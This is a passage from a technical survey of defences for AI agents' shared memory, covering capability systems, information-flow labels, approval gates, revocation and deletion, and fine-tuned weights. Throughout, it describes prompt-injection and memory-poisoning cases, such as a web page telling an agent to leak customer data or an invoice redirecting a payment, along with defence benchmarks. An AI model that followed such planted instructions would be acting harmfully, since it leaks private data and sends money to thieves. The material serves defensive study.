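The zero may overstate the problem, though. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of injection defences, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tools. Better policies might therefore have helped with some tasks, but they would not have let the planner respond to a login page it had never seen.

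### Where the content goes next

A capability controls who may read m2 but not where its content goes afterwards. If Chloe's helper may write to a team document, it can read the report at 9:35 and put a paraphrase in that document at 9:40. The gateway would allow both calls because the helper is authorized to make each one. The paraphrase stays in the document after the helper's token expires at 10:30.

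This is the confinement problem that Lampson described in 1973. In 1984, Boebert argued that a system relying only on capabilities could not solve it. Miller and colleagues reconstruct his argument, which applies to the company's agents as follows.

Suppose Ana's agent handles more sensitive material than Chloe's. It is allowed to read Chloe's notes but not write to them, so that nothing from the pay review can reach Chloe. Chloe's agent has a capability to write to the notes and stores that capability in them. When Ana's agent reads the notes, it obtains the capability too and can use it to copy the pay review into them.

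Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject the assumption that a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data and have separate rights for transferring each. If Ana's agent may read only data from Chloe's notes, it never receives the capability. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro similarly object to supposed proofs that capabilities can't enforce confinement, arguing that these analyses consider only changes to the arrangement of access rights.

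Boebert's argument still holds where capabilities are plain strings of characters, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for language models because they read and write text. If a token worked for anyone who held it, an agent could paste it into a shared memory and another agent could use it. AgentCap prevents this by checking who presents the token.

The reply to Boebert stops capabilities from spreading to agents that shouldn't have them. It doesn't help when an agent legitimately holds both a capability to read the pay review and one to write to Chloe. To prevent that leak with capabilities alone, the company has to avoid giving both to the same agent. The helper could have read access to m2 and no way to communicate except by replying to Chloe's agent. That would confine the helper, but Chloe's agent may be able to send the reply to many other places. The company would in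 effect be temporarily isolating each task, which is a finer-grained version of using separate stores.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that can acquire new tools and start other agents. At the first of its two gates, the agent needs a capability for the operation, and the operation must fall within the current task, satisfy the policy and stay within budget. The runtime adds a second gate that checks the data's labels against the recipient. If the agent tries to send the pay review to Chloe, its right to use the messaging tool doesn't help it pass the second gate. Data also keeps its labels when the agent passes it to a helper.

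Zhang's delegation rule lets an agent preserve or narrow its rights but never widen them. New tools may expand what an agent can request without expanding its authority over existing resources. The system completed all 33 tasks in a test, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals. Zhang does not claim to stop a permitted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

### Capabilities that the compiler can follow

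Odersky and colleagues combine the two approaches in a programming language. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code holds. TACIT wraps secret data in a container called Classified. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects any code that works on the contents unless it can establish that the code holds no capabilities, and so can't write a file, send a message or contact a website.

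If m2 were in such a container, an agent could have a trusted local model summarise it, and the summary would stay in its own container. When the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent sees only "Classified(****)". Other capabilities can be temporary. For instance, the agent may get access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access for later.

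This addresses the leak that ordinary capability checks miss. An agent may be allowed both to read m2 and to write to a team document, but a program that passes m2's contents to the document won't compile. The protection also covers code the agent writes later, so the agent doesn't need a complete plan at the start and can decide what to do next after seeing ordinary results. This may suit AgentDyn's tasks better than CaMeL does, although Odersky and colleagues did not test that.

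One experiment tested whether secrets in a software project reached the agent's output. Two models each had 131 trials, including some with planted instructions and some in which users asked for the secrets directly. With the containers, neither model leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. When users asked for the secrets outright or with a false story, MiniMax without the containers revealed them in 8 of 11 trials.

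Writing Scala did not noticeably hurt the agents' performance. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming problems, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo is less favorable. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and CaMeL's figures come from its original tests.

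| Model and system | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable, but with o4-mini, CaMeL did better in every setting and far better on office work. Under AgentDojo's scoring, one attack against TACIT succeeded, although the agent booked the hotel the user wanted and only quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel.

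TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the library of permitted operations and the local model that reads the secrets. It doesn't cover outside programs the agent starts, or signals such as how long a computation takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a language designed for security, because Python's loose typing and error handling make flows harder to control.

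The experiments also had a single user, who was allowed to see every secret. The company's memories have overlapping sets of readers, so each container would need its own reader set, which brings back label creep. The containers also don't protect the supplier's payment. If the agent has the right to pay and Ana asks it to use the invoice, a program that sends the money to the thief's account still compiles.

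## Releasing restricted information and approving untrusted information

Reading more memories can only make a context's label stricter. With three people and two trust levels, the company's assistant can tighten its context's label at most four times, after which nobody may see what it writes and nothing it writes may decide an action. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if a call fails because too few people may read the context, or because the context isn't trusted enough, reading more will never make it pass.

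But the labels also forbid some ordinary work. Ben may want to tell Chloe that a colleague handled the outage well, which he knows partly from the pay review, m1. He needs a declassification, which deliberately widens the information's reader set. Ana has to pay a genuine supplier whose account number arrived in an outside email. She needs an endorsement, which deliberately raises the information's trust level. Both record that someone entitled to decide has taken responsibility for using the information, which may still be harmful or false.

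### Who decides, what they release and when

| Question | Telling Chloe something from the pay review (m1) | Paying the account on the invoice (m4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Ana, who owns the review | Ana, after phoning the supplier |
| What does the decision cover? | One sentence | The account number, but not the rest of the email |
| When does it apply? | This message only | This payment, or perhaps later ones too |

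A decision that leaves any of these unspecified can allow more than anyone intended. If Ana agrees to "share the pay review" but means only one compliment in it, the software may send the whole review. If her approval of the account number never expires, it still applies after the supplier closes the account.

Recent systems differ most on how long an approval lasts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a person approve a whole piece of data, which then counts as trusted for the rest of the task. APPA ties each approval to one exact tool call. In *PerMIT*, an approval covers one exact value for one tool, and the agent can reuse that approval while the approved copy stays in memory. A longer-lasting approval saves the user from repeated questions, but it also gives a mistaken approval more chances to do harm.

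### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

Suppose the web page, m3, contains a hidden instruction to send Chloe everything known about the customer. If the assistant obeys and asks Ben whether to send the message, the attacker has already caused a release to be considered and influenced its contents. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers set out in 2001, forbids this, because an attacker who controls untrusted data must not be able to trigger a release or influence what it reveals. One test is to run the system twice, changing only the untrusted text. If the two runs release different secrets, the release isn't robust.

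Under Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel, only a trusted context can release information to new readers without a person's approval. This restriction is the robust part of the rule. Requiring a person's approval when the context is untrusted is a weaker safeguard, because an attacker may have caused the request and all the protection then depends on the person's answer. Microsoft's sample code identifies people in the request only by their user IDs, which are long strings of letters and digits. Ben could hardly judge a release to Chloe from that, so a real product would need to show names.

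An attacker can also influence what the sample releases, because it checks the trust level of the context but not of the message. An agent like FIDES keeps its context trusted by having a quarantined model read untrusted text. If that model summarised m1 and m3 together, an instruction hidden in m3 could control which line of the pay review it included. The agent would then send the summary to Chloe without asking anyone, because the agent had never read m3. Checking the message's trust level as well would prevent this, but the assistant could still include the pay review by mistake when everything it has read is trusted.

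### Answers in a fixed format

A release is easier to judge when it has only a few possible outputs. Suppose Chloe is planning training, and the company lets her ask which of eight skills a colleague should work on next. An isolated model reads the colleague's pay review and picks one skill. That choice reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however much the review contains.

A hundred such answers can reveal up to 300 bits, enough for 37 characters of ordinary text. Nine can convey an eight-digit account number, since 8⁹ is about 134 million. These are upper limits. If the isolated model answered the same question honestly each time, the answers after the first would add nothing. It would reach the limits only by encoding the secret in its choices, which an injected instruction might make it do. A company that relies on small answers therefore needs to keep a running total of the bits that could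 have been revealed about each secret.

If Chloe can tell when the model fails to choose, each question has nine possible outcomes, including failure, so a hundred questions can reveal up to 317 bits. When its agent searches untrusted memory, *PerMIT* avoids this kind of signal by giving the agent the same reply whether the search found something, found nothing or crashed.

A fixed format limits how much information an answer can carry, but the answer can still be false. The model might choose "writing" when the answer in the review is "negotiation", and the format check would pass it. The check is almost no help with the supplier's invoice, because a thief's account number is also a string of digits of the expected length.

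### Disposable branches and approvals for one call

Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, checks a tool call before it runs and the result before the model sees it. The early check matters when one tool both reads and sends data. Suppose a tool finds notes about a customer and emails them to Chloe in a single step. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so checking only the current label would allow the call. APPA combines that label with the label it expects the tool's data to have. If the tool would read the pay review, Chloe is not in the combined reader set, and APPA blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

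When APPA refuses a call, it tells the agent what could make the call acceptable:

- The agent can complete a step that has to come first, such as logging a legal check.
- An authority can approve this exact call.
- A registered program can replace the data with a cleaned copy, for example without names.
- A registered program can assign a label to data that arrived without one.
- The agent can do the reading in a disposable branch.
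- The agent can accept a stricter label and carry on under it.

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. Suppose Ben wants to know how long the repair will take and then wants the assistant to restart the server. Reading m3 directly would make the assistant's context untrusted and block the restart. Instead, the assistant starts a branch and specifies the form of the answer beforehand, such as a number of hours from 0 to 72 and a yes or no for whether the server needs a restart. The branch reads m3, becomes untrusted, and returns "6, yes". The software checks the answer's form, and the branch's conversation is deleted. The assistant gets the answer without having read the web page itself.

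The software trusts the branch's answer only if the company has decided to trust answers of this form. In that case, the assistant's context stays trusted and the restart can go ahead. Otherwise the answer remains untrusted, and using it lowers the assistant's trust level. A malicious page could have made the branch answer "yes" falsely, so the decision to trust such answers is an endorsement, even if someone made it months earlier in a settings file.

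Each branch inherits its parent's label and conversation. If branches started with a clean label, an assistant that had read the pay review could open a branch and have it write to Chloe. The software also cancels any pending approvals when a branch starts. Discarding a branch removes only what it read and doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

As in Louck's origin-bound authority, an approval covers one exact call and works only once. The authority that gives it may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The authority checks the call exactly as the software will make it, with every value filled in, and can approve only the kinds of exception that the company has allowed it to. Approving a call does not change any labels.

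### What APPA's proofs and tests establish

The main theorem is that a call that fails a release check can run only with approvals for that exact call, and that those approvals authorise nothing afterwards. A corollary extends this to an attacker who controls every word the model reads. Such an attacker can't forge an approval or widen what an authority may approve, but may still persuade an authority to approve something harmful within those limits. Another theorem is that a running branch can't change its parent's label, and that the label stays unchanged if the parent discards the branch.

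APPA also comes with a proof that it will find a way around a refusal whenever its registered rules contain one. The proof relies on there being finitely many labels, completed steps and requirements, so a search can try every combination. The search can't find a route that nobody registered, such as asking a colleague to change who may open a file.

All of this assumes that the company has described its tools correctly and that the checking programs work. One of these assumptions is easy to break because APPA records what each tool reports. If a payment goes through but the connection drops, the record shows no payment. A rule against paying twice would then let the assistant pay again, unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

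Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks on poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office jobs they designed. In half the runs, the system prompt encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. The ranges in the table cover all three models and both kinds of prompt.

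| Benchmark | Tasks completed with APPA | Attacks with APPA | Tasks completed without enforcement | Attacks without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0% | 83.3–97.5% | 11.7–66.7% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0% | 88–93% | 30–38% |

No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's checks on. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs, which would put the true success rate of attacks below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. Also, nobody searched for new attacks aimed at APPA's weak points.

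The loss of usefulness was small on Bench-Corp and considerable on AgentThreatBench. APPA did worst on the memory-poisoning tasks, where it completed only 17 to 29 of every 50 runs. This was partly due to the scoring, since three of the ten memory tasks usually failed because a correct answer lacked the exact phrase the benchmark requires. Memory answers were also scored more leniently without enforcement, so the true loss is probably smaller than the table shows.

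Much of APPA's usefulness comes from branches and suggested remedies. With Luna on Bench-Corp, APPA completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either version, so these features did not measurably reduce safety.

Two configurations of FIDES, the label-tracking system, completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp's tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. These results are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the researchers' policies for it left out the rules about exact recipients and required steps that Bench-Corp tests. Kravchenko, the corresponding author, lists an address at the company Archestra. The same group built APPA, designed one of the benchmarks and set up the rival systems, so an independent test would be valuable.

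### One gate for everything untrusted

APPA works on a running conversation, while *PerMIT*, by researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, describes an approval system built around persistent memory. As in FIDES, a quarantined model (the "reader") reads the untrusted text, and the main agent gets only a reference to it (a "handle"). The agent works with memory through seven operations.

| Operation | What it does | What the agent gets back |
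|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a note the agent has written | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Fetches a stored item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the reader find a value in untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader summarise untrusted memory | A handle, because the summary is still untrusted |
| Display | Shows something to the user | An acknowledgement |
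| Confirm | Asks for approval of an exact value for a stated use | The decision |
| Evict | Deletes one of the user's own items | An acknowledgement |

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The reader finds the account number, and the agent passes its handle to the payment tool. The software stops at the approval gate and shows Ana the exact number, where it came from and what she asked for. If she accepts, the software saves a trusted copy for use with the payment tool and makes the payment. The original stays untrusted. If she refuses, the software does neither. The approver can also be a language model, or a person and a model together.

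Under Action Integrity, the first of two theorems, every value that reaches a tool that can do damage is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The proof assumes that the software labels data correctly by source, that saved items never change, that the screen shows exactly the value the tool will receive, and that a person who clicks "accept" means to approve that value for that tool. The last assumption fails if the person clicks carelessly or if a model doing the approving makes a mistake.

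The theorem covers each value separately, so it does not rule out wrong combinations of approved values. Suppose Ana has approved two suppliers' accounts and the amounts owed to them, £400 and £40,000, for use in the payment tool. The agent could then send £40,000 to the supplier owed £400, and no gate would open. Requiring approval for each exact call, as in APPA, would prevent this, but Ana would have to approve every routine payment. *PerMIT* suggests reviewing combinations of values as future work.

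The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, concerns what the agent decides to do. Imagine two runs in which the user types the same things, the models make the same random choices and everything trusted starts out identical. The untrusted memory may be completely different. Let D be the full record of what the software displayed at its gates and what the user decided, and let B be everything the agent did. Then

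D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⇒ B(run 1) = B(run 2)

The theorem means that a planted memory can influence the agent only through something that appears in the record. This is noninterference, except for what the gate deliberately lets through. The theorem doesn't require the decisions at the gate to be right, so an attacker who tricks Ana there still succeeds, but the record shows where it happened. It also doesn't cover timing. The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems for single-user runs of any length, but not for the shared version of the system.

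PerMIT's labels would keep the thief's account number away from the payment tool, but they have no reader sets, so they wouldn't stop the assistant from repeating the pay review to Chloe.

Proving a design secure does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. Das and colleagues had proved Trojan Hippo's label policy secure, but when it was tested with the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups. The email search recorded in one place that the session had read untrusted text, but the check on outgoing email read from another.

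### How much the gate contributed

The PerMIT paper also tested its own system against Trojan Hippo's delayed attacks. The tests placed the poison in untrusted memory and then tried to pass the attacker's address to the email tool, so the result didn't depend on whether the agent was fooled. When a model made the decision at the gate, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models or three others.

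Little of that protection came from the gate's decisions. In a control where the gate accepted everything, attacks still succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time on the main models, often because the isolated reader had returned something harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even with ordinary memory and no defence. Each configuration also had only 20 cases, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The theorems are therefore better evidence for PerMIT than these tests.

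The tests are useful for measuring how much a gate's mistakes reduce performance. With a gate that always decided correctly, the main models averaged 89% to 97% across seven kinds of ordinary work. The range was 83% to 93% when each model checked its own requests, and 71% to 87% with two small Qwen models at the gate. The small models refused 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

### Many approvals for one shared item

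Once Chloe has checked and approved a repair procedure, it seems wasteful to make everyone else check it too, so PerMIT lets approvals of shared items accumulate. In the tested settings, an item becomes "community-confirmed" once ten different users have approved the same text for the same use, and later users can then skip the gate. A single rejection freezes the item. The next eligible users who want it then act as a panel of up to 31. The item can proceed if twenty of them vote to accept it, and it is removed from the shared pool if twelve vote to reject it.

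*PerMIT* bounds the chance that a poisoned item gets through in one attempt. Let *q* be the chance that an honest reviewer catches it, *N* the number of approvals required and *f* the number of identities the attacker controls. The bound is

P(poison approved) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(panel wrongly accepts)

With q = 0.6, N = 10 and f = 2, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel term is 0.83% if one of the attacker's identities can sit on the panel, so the total is about 0.9%. Requiring more approvals reduces only the first term, so once that term is small, further approvals barely lower the total.

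Multiplying the verifiers' error rates is valid only if their errors are independent. Suppose five verifiers each wrongly approve 5% of poisoned items. Independent verifiers would all approve the same poisoned item with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five run on one model and share its blind spots, the probability can be as high as 5%, which is 160,000 times greater.

The paper's theorem doesn't assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, because *q* is the lowest chance of catching the item whatever the earlier reviewers decided. If five reviewers share a blind spot, that chance is zero once the first has been fooled, and the bound rises to 100%, which is true but not useful. The paper's simulations also show that correlated mistakes raise the risk, and the paper recommends reviewers from different models and user groups. A company would therefore have to measure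 how often reviewers miss the same items, which an average error rate doesn't show.

The test with real agents did not follow that advice, since a single model family did all of the exploring, checking and reviewing in each run. Communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents solved simulated telephone-support problems, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's notes. None of the researchers' 12 injection attempts became community-confirmed. This result can't show how an attack tuned to one family's blind spot would fare, and the researchers leave searches for such attacks to future work.

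New agents then tried 24 other support tasks, twice each. The table gives their average scores, in percent, with notes from the communities of 90.

| Model | No shared notes | Approved notes | All notes, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

Approved notes helped, although for GLM-5 the gain across all community sizes was too small to distinguish from chance. Unfiltered notes helped more for every model, because the approval process also held back useful ones. With Sonnet, 48 of 71 notes were available after filtering. In a banking version of the test, sharing made no detectable difference, probably because agents could already look up what they needed.

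Accumulated approvals work for information like m3, which many people can read and check, but not for the invoice, because hardly anyone but Ana knows which account is right. A company with three employees also could never collect ten approvals.

### Planning to ask less often

Every approval takes a person's attention, so an agent should avoid needing one. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES for this purpose. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the rules that will apply to its plan, so it may read an untrusted email it doesn't need and then be unable to act. Prudentia gives the model the context's current label and each tool's rule. Before opening hidden text, the model must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it will make afterwards.

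If the model does need the text, it can choose how to involve the user. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each require a trusted context. The model can ask the user to endorse the email and then do all ten jobs, or it can read the email without endorsement and ask for approval ten times. Answering one question is easier for the user, but endorsing the email is riskier than approving any one job, because an instruction hidden at the bottom of the email would become trusted along with the list.

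Prudentia has no matching way to declassify information. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the decision to release private information depends on the situation, and that a person can judge this better for each tool call than for a whole piece of data. The pay review supports their view, because Ana might be willing to let Chloe read one line of it in one message.

They also object to how researchers usually measure how much label checks limit an agent. Earlier tests counted only the tasks that a protected agent finished without any approval, then compared them with an unprotected agent that could act freely. Real products rarely allow that and often ask for approval before each consequential action. On the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action finished only 24.3% of tasks without asking. Label checks let the agent finish more tasks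 on its own, raising the share to 35.5% with simple checks, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with Prudentia.

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. On WASP, a web browser test, it needed no approvals, but the user's only tasks there were to comment on a post or upvote it, and neither requires reading untrusted text.

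These figures show the number of questions but don't measure how well people answer them. The researchers assumed that people would approve every harmless request and stop every attack. If people did that reliably, frequent questions would only be annoying.

People who see too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Microsoft warns that routine approvals erode vigilance. Kolluri and colleagues make the same argument, but they rely on studies from 2011 and 2016, well before today's agents. Neither their paper nor those on APPA and PerMIT measured how real users behave at an approval gate. The concern is still reasonable. If one request in a thousand is an attack, someone who accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time and may never find out about the attack.

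In PerMIT's tests, the gate opened between 98 and 125 times in 120 checks of ordinary work, which suggests about one request per check. When several values need approval together, the software shows them all and applies one decision to the whole batch. The researchers concede that people may not review everything they are shown. If Ana rejects the thief's account number, the agent can ask again at the next attempt, and PerMIT doesn't limit how many times it can ask.

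## Revocation, deletion and leaks by inference

A correct reader set or approval can become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose Chloe moves off the outage project and should no longer see the outage report, m2. Ben can remove her from its reader set in seconds, but agents have been using m2 for weeks, and its contents may now be in many other places.

| Where m2 may survive | What is there | What keeps it from Chloe |
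|---|---|---|
| The shared store | The report itself | A smaller reader set |
| Summaries, extracted facts and profiles | Text that a model wrote from the report | New reader sets, worked out from source links |
| The search index | Embeddings, from which an attacker can recover much of the text | The same reader check before every search |
| Caches, plans and open conversations | Text or numerical state that an agent is still using | Clearing them and starting a fresh agent instance |
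| Other agents' notes and shared files | Copies and paraphrases | Finding each copy, if anyone recorded the copying |
| Free database pages, logs and backups | Old text that nothing has overwritten | Encryption, or destroying the storage |
| Model weights | Whatever the model learned from the report in training | Taking the model away from her |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that Mem0's delete operation writes the deleted memory's old text into a history table. No software can remove what Chloe remembers or has already downloaded.

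### Three meanings of deletion

After Chloe's move, the software only has to block her future reads, because Ben still needs m2. If the customer demands that the company erase the record, nobody should be able to read it again, even from an old backup. If the company has also trained a model on m2, it may have to remove the report's influence from the weights, a process called machine unlearning.

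Liu's audience-bound memory is designed to provide the first of these. A change in permissions applies from the next call to the model, and withdrawing a memory also withdraws everything derived from it. A call already in progress keeps the old permissions. Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, is designed to provide physical erasure, in the sense that the stored copies become permanently unreadable. Both designs leave model weights out of scope.

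A failed search is poor evidence of erasure, because someone who reads the storage directly may still find the text. Lin and colleagues also propose a test for changes in project membership. It compares three continuations of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses and regains it.

### Finding what came from m2

Suppose the assistant wrote a repair estimate from m2 and m3 (the repair procedure), and later used the estimate in a profile of the customer. If each memory has links to its sources, the software can use them to trace forward from m2 to the estimate and the profile. After Chloe's move, m2's reader set is {Ben}, so the estimate's reader set becomes {Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}, and the profile's reader set shrinks in the same way. If the company is erasing m2, the software withdraws both the estimate and the profile and may write new versions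 from the remaining sources.

Deletion is more effective when it also covers everything derived from the deleted item, directly or indirectly. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills, some of them harmful. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all.

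LinEra avoids having to find the descendants. It encrypts each memory under a separate key and computes the key of a derived memory *d* from the keys of its sources, p₁ to pₘ:

key(d) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), F(S, tag(d)))

Here S is the store's secret, F produces a different value for each memory's tag, and H mixes its inputs irreversibly. An original memory such as m2 has the key F(S, tag(m2)). Nobody can compute the repair estimate's key without that key, or the profile's key without the estimate's.

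To make m2 unrecoverable, the software changes S so that it can still produce every value except m2's. S generates these values through a branching tree of random-looking seeds. The software deletes the seeds on the path to m2 and keeps those that branch off it, which adds at most 32 seeds per deletion. Old encrypted copies of m2 then become useless, provided nobody copied S beforehand. The change locks out Ben as well as Chloe, so it suits the customer's demand but not Chloe's move.

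LinEra records everything in the model's context as a source, the same cautious rule that label-tracking systems use. To test it, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from them. After the deletions, they gave an attacker every file and the current keys. Ordinary deletion left 70 secrets exposed in some form. Giving each item an independent key left 67 exposed, because the model had copied them into other memories. LinEra left none exposed, but when it recorded only the three most likely sources of each memory, the topics of 13 secrets could still leak.

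The cautious rule also deletes a lot of harmless material. If a memory depends on *f* conversation turns and the software forgets a random share *p* of all turns, the memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)^f. With f = 100 and p = 1%, the chance is 37%. In the test, forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions with the help of earlier summaries. The answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving sources restored the score to 27.9 and required one more model call for each affected session.

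When the model wrote memories from only four turns at a time, forgetting 1% erased 3.8% of the memories, and the answer score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A builder could make this change with little downside, and it would probably slow label creep too.

If Ben repeated the outage details in another message, forgetting m2 leaves that message intact. LinEra also leaves the links between memories unencrypted, so someone who steals the store can see that a forgotten memory existed and how many others came from it.

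### What software must remember about withdrawn rights

To revoke permissions correctly, a system also needs to record who granted them. Suppose the company lets Chloe read m2 and pass that right on, and she gives it to a reporting agent. If the company then withdraws her right, the agent should lose access too, unless the company had also given it permission directly. A list of who could read m2 before the withdrawal would be the same with or without that direct permission, so the list alone can't determine whether the agent should keep access.

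Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, calculate how much such a list leaves out. Arrange the company and N other people and agents in a chain, each passing the right to the next. Any extra grant that skips forward along the chain changes nobody's current access, but it can decide who keeps access after a later revocation. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and so at least

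2^(N(N − 1)/2)

histories that agree on current access but need different treatment later. For ten people and agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Software needs only 45 bits to tell them apart, so storage is no obstacle. The practical lesson is to keep the record of who granted what, because nobody can reconstruct it from the current permissions. If nobody could ever revoke a right, a list of who currently has it would be enough.

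A language model's own notes are an unreliable way to track the effects of a revocation. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. Four models that saw a short extract of the history got both answers right in 0 to 2 of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the current decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The comparison partly tests whether the models had the necessary facts, since no model can tell two cases apart if the extract omits the grant that distinguishes them. But in other tests, models that kept their own records sometimes wrote invalid records and sometimes answered wrongly from valid ones.

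Some access rights should end automatically. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of a task. In the main example, the agent must copy a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file, requests access to the second, and gets a handle that works only for that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's available actions and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Only trusted events, such as a test result or a person's decision, can close a grant, and the agent can't close or extend one by writing that it has finished.

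Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. After the grants should have ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse them, and the other version allowed all ten. The refusals follow directly from the design, so the more informative result is that both versions completed the tasks equally well. The sample is small. Someone also has to write a contract for each task that lists the starting permissions, the possible extras and what ends them. A contract that grants too little blocks legitimate work.

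Cancelling a handle doesn't clear the agent's context, so Chloe's agent needs a fresh instance as well as fewer rights. A right can also end after a call has passed its check, so the software must check again immediately before the call takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a 2024 security flaw in the build system Jenkins that let people rebuild a run after someone had revoked approval for its script.

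Old approvals pose the same danger. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how eight production coding agents store them and whether an attacker could deliberately collect approvals to use later in one harmful action.

### Memory trained into weights

A company can also fine-tune a model by training it on the company's own documents. The model can then use what it learned without a search, but no reader check limits which users can get that information from it. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn that existing access controls can fail completely when people with different privileges use one model trained on all their data.

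Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a strict rule. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. A leak from the weights then can't tell users anything they were not already allowed to read. The cost is in coverage, as the company's four memories show:

| Training data | Who may use the model | Permitted pairs of person and memory |
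|---|---|---|
| m3 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 3 |
| m2, m3 | Ben, Chloe | 4 |
| m1, m2, m3, m4 | Ben | 4 |
| m1, m3, m4 | Ana, Ben | 6 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the most such pairs, which here is the last one. That combination leaves out the outage report, and Chloe can't use the model at all. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, so their method starts from the existing reader sets and looks for a good combination. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on a customer's data.

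This rule makes revocation awkward. If Ben and Chloe share a model trained on m2 and m3, Chloe loses access to the whole model when she moves, including what it learned from the repair procedure, and she would need another trained on m3 alone. Bhatt and colleagues also consider differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. They argue that it suits companies badly because a secret often appears in many related records, and protecting them as a group would make the model much less useful.

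Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the main model unchanged, make the division finer. *SEQR* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which trains separate adapters on different groups of data and loads only those a user is permitted to use. The company can block Chloe by no longer loading the outage adapter for her, and it can erase m2 by retraining or deleting that adapter and keeping the rest.

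Questions that need several adapters are harder to handle. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains one adapter for each subject area and can merge those that a role is allowed to use, but the merged adapters may interfere with one another. The system also has to choose the right adapters for each question. *SEQR* warns that a component trained on every group's data to make this choice could itself leak information, and it selects adapters without such training. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on raw data and others on masked or deliberately blurred data, then chooses between them for each request.

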